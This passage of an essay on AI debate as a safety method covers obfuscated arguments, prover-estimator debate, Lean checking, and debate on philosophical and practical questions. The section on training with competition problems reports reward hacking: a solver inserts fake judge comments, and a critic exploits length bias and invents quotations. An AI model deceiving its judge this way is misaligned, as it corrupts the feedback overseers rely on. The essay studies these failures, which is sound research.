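The debater can then divide each of these claims in a similar way. To defend a claim P, it chooses another uncertain statement B and claims both that B implies P and that "B implies P" implies P. If P is true, both new claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

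If each step of an ordinary 1,000-step proof independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, even though no single step looks wrong. Each step of the obfuscated argument also has about a 99.9% chance of being right, but the chance that they are all right is zero. A judge who looks at one step can't tell the two arguments apart. Checking 100 steps at random would miss the flaw in the obfuscated argument about 90% of the time.

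The judge would also have to be very precise. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments from the physics debates. At the points where a judge would have had to decide, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. They thought judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably more precision than judges can manage.

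These difficulties greatly weaken the theory's guarantee. With perfect debaters, cross-examination had extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust debate only on questions in MA. These are questions with proofs of manageable length that a fast judge can verify using random checks.

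This is a smaller loss for mathematics than it sounds, because published proofs are short enough to write down and so could still fall within the class.

### Writing out the whole proof

If the debaters can write out the whole argument, the honest side can find any mistake by reading it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, turns this into rules under which one debater writes down every step and the judge checks only the step that the other disputes.

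An honest debater can always win under these rules with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, no matter how long the argument is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

These rules would stop the trick with RSA-2048. The dishonest debater would have to show its working for the claim that there are no factors below X, and testing every possible factor could mean going through about 10^308 numbers. If it wrote a shorter argument instead, at least one step would be wrong, and its opponent could find that step by checking each one.

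The debaters have to write their argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. A proof that takes a thousand pages for specialists might take a hundred thousand for anyone else.

The method also depends on good human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps. They do cover disagreement by having the debater state the probability that a person would accept a step, which the judge tests by asking for many opinions.

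The number of opinions needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the individual steps. If the probability of acceptance changes by at most δ at every step, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kδ. In a proof that one bad step would invalidate, K can be as large as the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, K² is a million, so it would be easier to check every step once. Even when K is 1, the procedure in the paper needs a fixed but impractical number of opinions, roughly 20 million.

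Mathematics can avoid this cost if its steps are so clear that everybody who understands them agrees. A single check then settles the dispute.

Writing everything out may even make the opponent unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient methods in which a single AI has to convince the judge.

### Doubting a proof without finding the flaw

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can explore only part of it. Prover-estimator debate, which UK AISI's safety case relies on, lets the honest side express doubt about an argument without having to locate the mistake.

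Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true, and Alice chooses one estimate to dispute. If she correctly says whether it is too high or too low, her reward depends on the size of the error. They repeat this until the last claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that claim into ten in the same way, his next error will be about one point, so obfuscation helps her very little.

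Unfortunately, Bob can use the same tactic against a correct proof. He could say that exactly one of its 1,000 steps is wrong and that he doesn't know which. His estimate for each step would be off by only 0.1 percentage points, yet he would be completely wrong about the proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't cause a large error about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

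| A true claim and the argument for it | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| A theorem whose proof needs all of its 1,000 steps | 1,000 |
| "Most studies support this drug", when two-thirds of them do | 4 |
| A theorem with three separate proofs, any one of which is enough | 1 |

The figure for the drug comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the other two follow from their definition. When every step is necessary, errors can occur in different steps at different times, so their chances add up. With three separate proofs, the theorem is left unproved only if all three fail together.

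### Are long proofs stable enough?

Dividing a long proof into halves doesn't make it stable. Each division has a ρ of 2, because a mistake in either half would invalidate the whole proof. Reducing about 1,000 steps to one takes ten divisions, and the factors multiply to 2^10, or 1,024.

This matters for training because, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ raised to the number of rounds. For a proof that needs every step, that is about as many debates as there are steps, so debate would save developers no work compared with checking the whole proof.

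Some proofs could tolerate mistakes better. If mathematicians have several independent proofs of an important lemma, a mistake in one of them does little damage. Alice also needs only one stable way to divide her argument, and training rewards her for looking for it. If she can't find one, the method rejects her proof, even if it is correct.

Most proofs probably have too many indispensable steps for this to help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest checking the mathematical parts of a debate by computer and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims, such as those based on noisy experiments.

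### Training models on competition problems

The theory describes debaters who play well, but developers have to train debaters to do so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind, using problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number.

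One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a criticism of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

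The judge stayed the same throughout, while the solver and critic kept learning. The researchers knew the right answers but, in debate training, used them only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the known answers.

| What the training rewarded | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's votes, without a critic | 72.6% |
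| The judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Matching the known answer | 77.3% |

The judge model solved 66.7% of the new problems on its own. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, but the gain was only about two percentage points.

Kenton and colleagues think what happened after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to win votes with wrong answers. It began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from a critic who wasn't there. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

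This would be valuable on problems where nobody knows the answers. Developers couldn't measure accuracy there, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training, below the level reached with known answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know why. In a separate test, they used the known answers to train the critic to convince the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly, even though the same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong. They suspect that the judge's votes changed too little in response to the critic, or were too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

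Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented this in their experiments, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

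Length limits weren't enough to make the debates honest. In some experiments, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but the solver also relied on capital letters and accusations.

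The study is weak evidence about proofs because it scored only the final answers, and a solver could reach the right number through bad reasoning. Even if the critic exposed this, the judge still had to work out whether the number was right, which is much harder than checking one step. The prime-counting game avoids this difficulty because its rules let the judge name a winner by checking only the final step.

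### Letting a computer check the proof

A program can take over the judge's work if the proof is written in a formal language, of which Lean is the most familiar. If an obfuscated argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, the program rejects it at that step, so nobody has to guess where the mistake is. Technical terms aren't a problem because they all have exact definitions, and a debater can't sway the program by writing in capital letters.

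People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write this as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which (p − q)² is less than 5". On paper, this is a correct version of the conjecture.

In Lean, however, the condition could mean something else. If p and q are natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean treats 3 − 7 as 0. The pair 3 and 7 then meets the condition, and so does every other pair with the smaller prime first. Lean would accept an easy proof that shows nothing about twin primes.

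Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is usually much less work than checking a proof. A thousand-page proof may establish a theorem that takes three lines to state, although the definitions behind those lines can be long. Debate might help with this comparison. One AI could defend the translation while another looked for an example where the statement and its intended meaning disagree, such as 3 and 7, which the judge could check with a single subtraction.

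Research on debate has needed this kind of care itself. The error in the earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate came from defining stability with the probability of each claim given the others, instead of the probability of each claim by itself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes a Lean proof of one of its main theorems, but the formal version generates random numbers differently and uses different constants from the version in the text. The paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the formal version.

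### Hundreds of new proofs

Formal checking may struggle to keep up with the amount of mathematics AI can produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

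International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s. Mathematicians haven't confirmed either result.

About 42% of the main results have formal versions of their proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results still depend on people reading the proofs. OpenAI says that the results without formal versions could contain errors. On 7 October, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. These corrections are a poor guide to how many mistakes remain, because specialists had only just begun to read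 the manuscripts.

A smaller release in August had been easier to trust. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had published formal proofs of all ten results, with every step checked.

Debate could help reviewers with the proofs that nobody has formalised, although the October manuscripts are not a test of debate. One AI could defend a proof while another searched it for mistakes, and a mathematician could rule on the line in dispute. A sign error is a good target because it is in one place and is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. Debate would give the mathematician less protection against an obfuscated proof.

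Even when a proof is formal, checking its logic doesn't show whether the result is new or whether the question was important, as Techno-Science notes.

### When a right answer does harm

A mathematical answer can be dangerous even if the judge is certain to recognise that it is correct. Suppose an AI finds a fast way to factor numbers like RSA-2048. Anybody can check the results by multiplying the factors together. But some of the encryption that protects payments and private messages is secure only because nobody can factor such numbers quickly.

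AI systems already work on related problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results in several fields, including lattice cryptography, a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic spent $100,000 using its Claude model to look for cryptographic weaknesses, and Claude found some.

The formula for the break-even error rate assumed that acting on a right answer does good. But if criminals would use a correct factoring method to steal, its value to everyone else is negative. A wrong method would do no harm because it wouldn't work, so a more reliable debate would make the outcome worse.

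The same discovery could be useful if engineers learned of the weakness first and in secret. They could then replace the encryption before anybody attacked it, though this might take years.

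## Is debate unsafe for vague philosophical questions?

Debate is probably unsafe for a philosophical question if people will act on the answer in a way they can't undo. The 2020 comment on sorting questions gave the example "how should we decide on the future of the universe". The commenter didn't trust their own judgement on that question.

The judge in this example is fallible, and a decision about what to do with other galaxies could affect everyone who ever lives in them. Nobody could retrain the system and try again, so Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings doesn't apply.

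Even the harm from a wrong answer depends on philosophy. If it is good to create happy people, leaving a galaxy empty might mean losing trillions of good lives, but otherwise nobody has lost anything. People who disagree about this will also disagree about how reliable debate has to be before anyone should use it.

Many philosophical questions matter much less. If a ship's owners replace every plank, is it still the same ship? A wrong answer does no harm unless, say, a court has to decide who owns the ship.

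The commenter blamed vagueness and bias for people's poor judgement on hard philosophical questions. Judges also have no known answers to learn from, and they may lack the concepts they need to follow the arguments.

### Words that leave the answer open

Suppose two AIs debate which of these futures is better:

| | People | Average happiness | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small future | 10 billion | 8 | 80 billion |
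| Large future | 100 billion | 2 | 200 billion |

Alice chooses the large future because it contains more happiness, while Bob chooses the small one because the people in it are happier. Both did the arithmetic correctly, so the judge has to decide what "better" means.

Clearer wording would fix some vague questions. Someone who asks for the best phone can explain that they mean the one with the longest battery life. But replacing "Which future is better?" with "Which future contains more happiness?" swaps the philosophical question for an easier one. Cross-examination can stop a debater from switching between two meanings of "better", but it can't settle which meaning the judge should prefer.

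A vague philosophical question may have no right answer. In that case, debate can't be truth-promoting, because no strategy leads to the truth. One debater will still win, though, unless the rules allow a draw.

People can judge some vague questions reliably. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to define a bus exactly. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

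### No known answers

Experiments can measure debate's accuracy only on questions with known answers. But Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that developers want to use debate where they have no other source of truth, since otherwise they could train a system directly on the true answers.

Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, then moving to harder questions that involve values. This works only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. Expertise often doesn't, but they think judging skill might, because evaluating an argument is different from knowing a subject. Developers would have no direct way to check whether it carries over to ethics.

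Scientists face a milder version of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. According to Bowkis and colleagues, scientists correct their mistakes well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they aren't, as in psychology. Philosophers usually have even less evidence to check their views against. No experiment could show that a large population of slightly happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones.

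### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. For example, someone might accept the argument "All roses need water, and tulips need water, so tulips are plants" because tulips are plants, although the conclusion doesn't follow.

A judge is biased when they give an argument less weight than it deserves because they dislike its conclusion. Having a strong opinion before the debate isn't itself a bias, since a judge who starts out 90% sure of something should need good evidence to change their mind.

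A small model shows how this could affect a debate. Suppose a judge starts out 90% sure of a false view. In each round, the honest debater presents evidence that should lower the log-odds of that view by 2, and the opponent presents evidence that should raise them by 1.2. The judge gives full weight to evidence for the view but may discount evidence against it. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that neither side runs out of arguments.

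| Weight given to unwelcome evidence | Belief in the false view after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 77% | 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.8% |

A judge who gives unwelcome evidence more than 60% of its proper weight will eventually reject the false view. If the judge gives it less than 60%, a longer debate makes the judge more certain of the false view, even though the honest debater has the better evidence in every round.

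Irving and Askell suggested that debate could help good judges overcome their biases but make bad judges' biases worse. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even very good judges would fall below it on many of them.

### Controversial facts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people with strong prior beliefs. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Some judges interacted with two AIs that argued for opposite sides, and others with a single AI.

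On these claims, debate made judgements about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The improvement was smaller for sceptics, whose beliefs were wrong (4.7 points), than for people with mainstream beliefs, who were already closer to the truth (15.2 points). AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

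These results don't show much about philosophy. A debater can correct a false belief about a vaccine by describing a clinical trial the judge hadn't heard of. But two people can agree on every fact about the small and large futures and still disagree about which is better.

The researchers also knew which claims were true, so they could tell that the sceptics needed to change their minds. In a debate about ethics, nobody knows which judges start with the mistaken belief. If most people shared a moral error, debate might help the few who had avoided it much more than everyone else.

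### Concepts that nobody has made precise

A fair and careful judge can also misunderstand the question. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about whether two classes of computational problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and chose the debater who was lying. The honest debater didn't realise what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

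Asking questions helps in computer science because an expert can look up the definition of a term like the complexity class PP. When the term is "fairness" or "a good life", the debaters may be disagreeing about the definition itself.

One possible remedy is to express philosophical ideas in mathematics, so that judges can rely on the methods that make debate safer for proofs. In an online discussion with researchers from UK AISI, a critic of debate argued that this won't work in time, because philosophy is slow and people have no quick way to become confident that a formal version of a philosophical idea is correct.

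The critic gave two examples of formal solutions that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. One was decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally. The other was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. The critic knew of no philosophical formalisation that had held up over time.

A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from such a theory, but not that the theory is right. Similarly, it can't confirm that the Lean version of the twin prime conjecture states the conjecture correctly, but in that case mathematicians already agreed on what the conjecture meant.

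### When the parts are still fuzzy

When Alice miscounted the primes, debate narrowed the dispute to whether 15 is prime. A philosophical dispute may become smaller without becoming any easier.

Suppose Alice claims that people should settle other galaxies. Bob accepts that this is possible and that the settlers would be happy, but he denies that their happiness is a reason to create them. Alice asks the judge to compare an empty planet with one where a billion people live happily. She thinks the second is obviously better. Bob replies that nobody is worse off on the empty planet. The debate has removed the factual questions, but the judge still has to answer the philosophical question of whether people's happiness is a reason to create them.

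Bowkis and colleagues find that even tasks that look precise contain fuzzy parts. One of their examples is automated red teaming, in which AI agents test another system by trying to make it misbehave. The agents have to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the test, what a result means and how to present it. These decisions affect larger judgements, such as whether the experiment was valid.

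This is a serious problem for debate, because breaking a question into parts helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. The parts may also be hard to put back together, because philosophical arguments can share a weakness, like the ten research papers that all assume the same theory. For example, several arguments for creating more people could depend on the intuition that the planet with a billion happy people is better than the empty one.

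Philosophical debates sometimes end with a clear counterexample. Suppose Alice defines knowledge as a true belief that someone has good reason to hold. Bob describes a person who reads the time from a stopped clock showing three o'clock, when it happens to be three o'clock. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people would say this person doesn't know the time. This one example is enough to refute Alice's definition, just as one bad step is enough to refute a proof. It doesn't provide a better definition, though, so debate may be more useful for rejecting philosophical claims than for establishing them.

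Bob's example also depends on the judge's intuition about what counts as knowledge, and intuitions can conflict. Weinberg (2026), in *Where Intuitions Conflict*, describes a paper in which the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues from experiments that philosophical questions are puzzling because one person often has conflicting intuitions, rather than because different people have different ones. For example, the same person might feel both that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do, and that they can't.

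If Knobe is right, a debater could win without changing a judge's mind, by describing a case in a way that brings out whichever of the judge's two conflicting intuitions supports its side. Its opponent could do the same for the other intuition, and the verdict might depend on which description was more vivid. Choosing judges with different opinions wouldn't solve this, because the conflict would exist within each judge.

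### Philosophy inside practical problems

The 2020 comment extended its warning to problems whose solutions depend on philosophical answers. Such problems can look entirely technical.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a flood barrier that would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Economists usually give future costs less weight by applying a yearly discount rate. At 1% a year, preventing the damage is worth about $137 billion today, so the barrier is an excellent investment. At 5%, it is worth about $58 million, far less than the barrier costs.

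A debate about whether to build a flood barrier might help establish how high the water will rise and what the barrier will cost. But the right discount rate depends partly on whether the welfare of people born later should count for less, and a small disagreement about that can affect the decision more than all the engineering questions.

Separating the two questions would be safer. Debaters could work out what the barrier is worth at each rate, and people could then choose the rate another way. This would at least stop reliable engineering from giving people false confidence in the ethics. But this separation works only if somebody notices the philosophical assumption, and a debater that benefits from it has no reason to point it out.

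### What people would think after reflection

Irving and Askell give a reason to think that questions about values can have right answers even when people can't currently find them. For them, the right answer is the one someone would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked and had learned to avoid their biases. They call this reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for a state in which someone's general principles fit their judgements about particular cases.

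Under this standard, people can be wrong about their own values, so a debate could help correct their mistakes. A debater could point out that the judge had ignored a consequence or treated two similar cases differently. The judge might not have noticed this alone but could still recognise that it was true.

The standard of reflective equilibrium doesn't require anyone to discover what is objectively good. Irving and Askell say that philosophers dispute whether an objective good exists, and that developers can't yet train AI to aim for it. Someone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on what people believe could therefore object that a debate might reach reflective equilibrium and still give the wrong answer.

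They also acknowledge that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. Following Sugden, they doubt that each of us has a perfectly rational self inside, hidden only by psychological errors. If someone's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, reflection could lead them to any of several answers. A debater could then steer the judge towards one of these answers without saying anything false.

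Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about what is good even after reflection. They mostly discuss aligning AI with one person's values, because that is already difficult. But for a decision about the future of the universe, somebody would have to choose whose reflection counts.

### Finding better judges

Irving and Askell propose experiments to find out whether ordinary people can judge these debates. Some of the experiments would study biases that psychologists have already measured.

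One of their examples builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, varying whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American, which changed the chance of a reply. In a debate about whether to contact an applicant, an argument based on the name might look so obviously racist that some judges would reject it. Researchers wouldn't need to know which applicants deserved the job, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter.

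Consistency tests could be useful in philosophy. Researchers may not know which of two futures is better, but they can check whether judges change their verdict when the descriptions of those futures are reworded. Passing the test wouldn't show that a judge was right, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

Another proposal is to look for "superjudges". Irving and Askell were inspired by superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for at least a year.

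Researchers can identify the best forecasters by checking whether their predictions came true, but they usually can't check a judge's verdict on a philosophical question this way. They could instead compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts, other judges or people who had more time to think. But Irving and Askell point out that researchers would still need some questions with known answers to check whether this method identified good judges.

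Using several judges could make the verdict more or less reliable. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that drops to about 2%. Developers would therefore need to know whether each judge was more likely to be right than wrong. Judges who share a culture or a moral blind spot also wouldn't be independent.

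Irving has since written that he hopes to see more experiments on debate with human participants. He remains more hopeful about alignment than some of debate's critics. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate in August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. Their disagreement is broader than whether people can judge philosophy, and someone could share Irving's optimism about alignment without trusting a debate to settle ethics.

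### AI judges and divided opinion

In practice, AI models would probably do much of the judging, so it matters how they treat questions on which people disagree. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 such questions, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. One was whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones. Where the researchers had data on how people answered, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% agreed.

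The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles. A model answered a question directly, judged two short answers written by another copy of itself, or took part in a debate that another copy judged. They allowed a neutral answer or a tie in every role.

The models were fairly neutral when answering directly, but much more likely to take a side when judging or debating. A developer who saw a model give balanced answers might wrongly expect it to be a balanced judge. If the judge's verdicts served as rewards, another system could learn to take the same side.

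The judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and how well the debaters presented it. But in debates they tended to keep their initial opinion, whichever models were debating, so their verdicts mostly reflected what they already thought.

A neutral verdict can still be wrong, however. The questions included whether parallel universes exist and whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. People disagree about both, but some answers can still be better than others. A judge might also be right to take a side in a moral dilemma. The study shows that a model's role affects whether it takes a side, but it can't show which verdicts were mistaken.

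### Putting off the decision

Irving and Askell think an AI doesn't need to answer every question to be aligned. If it recognises that a decision depends on a disagreement between people, it can look for an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave people to deliberate further. They accept that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed, for example, has to steer one way or another. But they believe that, for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually a safe alternative.

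UK AISI has looked for debate methods that would report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people normally judge well. Such a method would be safer, but it might be of little use for philosophy if it reported uncertainty about every important question.

In the online discussion, a defender of UK AISI's work sympathised with the worry that humanity could align AI and still waste most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation. They saw this as a separate problem from making debate work. That is reasonable for a team whose safety case covers only AI research and excludes questions about values. So even if the team fully succeeded, that wouldn't make it safe to let a debate decide the future of the universe.

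Waiting is attractive for that question because people who have not yet settled a galaxy can still change their minds about it. But waiting is less safe if others won't, because a government or company confident in its own answer could act first despite everyone else's caution.

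## Is debate safe for practical advice?

Debate is probably safe for choosing a holiday, mainly because a bad holiday does little harm, but it is less clear that debate would find the best one. Irving and colleagues used "Where should I go on vacation?" to show how a short debate can reach the best answer. But in the 2020 comment on sorting questions, the commenter said they wouldn't trust their own judgement on nearly the same question, which they listed next to one about the future of the universe.

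### Alaska or Bali?

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice suggests a trip to Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge, who is also the traveller, thinks Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

The debaters continue until one of them resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because the traveller might have been sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster passport service.

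The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything in favour of each place, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Bob proposes Bali and Alice responds by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best choice. Irving and colleagues accept this because they expect a well-trained Alice to have started with Hawaii.

If the traveller can correctly compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of thousands. Alice names a place. If a better one exists, Bob names it and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The later exchange about passports gives the traveller facts they need to make the comparison.

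The argument therefore depends on the traveller ranking any pair correctly once the relevant facts are known. Irving and colleagues state this as a condition, and the commenter doubted that they could meet it.

### When the traveller can't rank the options

Alaska and Bali may be too different to compare, and Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice could argue this instead of arguing for either destination. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. He could if the two trips were alike except that Bali was cheaper. If Bali has beaches and Alaska has bears, he probably couldn't, and "it's hard to say" would be the honest answer. The judge must reward that answer only if a debater can justify it, because otherwise debaters could use it for every question.

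A traveller's preferences can also be circular. Suppose the traveller prefers Bali to Hawaii because it is cheaper, Hawaii to Alaska because it is warmer, and Alaska to Bali because it is more exciting. Whatever Alice says, Bob can name a place that the traveller likes better. If they answer at the same time, the game becomes rock, paper, scissors, and each debater's best strategy is to pick a destination at random. The debate still produces a winner, even though no destination is best for the traveller.

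Debate can also go wrong when the answer depends on many small considerations, as when one friend's recommendation outweighed ten mildly disappointed reviews because the debaters had too few turns. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This should work well for the cost of a trip, which is a simple sum. If Alice says that a trip to Bali costs £1,400, Bob can point to the one item she got wrong. Enjoyment is harder to total, because a beautiful beach adds little if it rains all week, and the traveller may not know how to combine the two.

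### When the debaters don't know what the traveller wants

In the reading experiments, debate helped because the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When someone wants advice about a holiday, some of the most important information is their own taste, which the debaters may not know. Kovařík and Carey make the same point about their restaurant example.

Suppose 80% of people who ask about holidays would prefer Bali to Alaska, and the debaters know nothing else about the person asking. Each debater has the best chance of winning by recommending Bali, so neither argues for Alaska. One traveller in five gets the wrong answer, even though neither debater has lied.

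Kovařík and Carey suggest letting the judge ask questions, and a traveller could also tell the debaters what they like. But people don't always know what they will enjoy. Someone might ask for an adventurous holiday and then enjoy a week of resting instead. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A claim about what the traveller will enjoy is similar, because nobody can check it until the trip.

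The debate may also change what the traveller wants. Suppose they come looking for a rest, and Alice describes the northern lights so well that they now want to see them. She may have helped them discover something they will love, or she may just have been persuasive. The right answer is Bali if we judge by the preferences they started with, and Alaska if we judge by their new ones. Bob can't settle which preferences should count, and he also has a reason to change what the traveller wants.

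Waiting before booking might help, because much of a persuasive conversation's effect can fade over time, but it may not fade before the traveller has to book.

### How much does a bad holiday cost?

An unreliable judge may not matter much here, because people find it hardest to choose between options that are almost equally good. Suppose one holiday is worth more to a traveller than another, and after the debate the traveller's estimate of the difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £300, a figure invented for this example.

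| True difference in value | Chance of choosing the worse holiday | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 43% | £22 |
| £225 | 23% | £51 |
| £600 | 2% | £14 |
| £1,000 | 0.04% | under £1 |

The traveller's average loss never exceeds about £51, however different the holidays are. In this case, the traveller loses very little even though the judge is wrong 43% of the time.

The protection disappears if a debater can choose the error. Suppose one holiday is really worth £600 more than the other, and a debater makes the worse one seem £1,000 better than it is. The traveller will choose the worse holiday about 91% of the time, so the average loss is about £545. Most people could still afford that mistake once.

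The same advice can do more damage when millions of people get it. A system that slightly favoured one hotel company might cost each traveller £20, or £20 million across a million travellers. Few of them would notice, because people see only the holiday they took. Someone who enjoyed Bali never learns that Alaska would have been better, and developers can't correct the error if nobody reports it.

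Advice can also become wrong because many people follow it. A quiet island may be the best choice for any one traveller, but not if the system sends 100,000 of them there in the same week. Debaters discussing one person's holiday would miss this unless they knew what the system was recommending to everyone else.

### Health and money

Financial mistakes can take much longer to discover. An investment of £100,000 grows to about £432,000 over 30 years at 5% a year. If fees reduce the return to 4%, it grows to about £324,000. By the time the investor notices the missing £108,000, the system may have given the same advice for decades. Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings doesn't apply here, because it depends on a short delay between a decision and the retraining that corrects it.

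Debate could still help with part of this decision. An opponent can point out the fee, and the investor can check it in the fund's documents before paying anything. Nobody can look up which fund will grow fastest.

Medical decisions also involve both facts and preferences. Suppose a patient with a painful knee is choosing between surgery and exercises. Debaters can quote clinical trials on how often the surgery succeeds, but no trial measures how much pain this patient would accept to avoid its risks. A debate that settles the facts and leaves the choice to the patient is safer than one that picks a treatment, although the patient may still weigh the risks badly.

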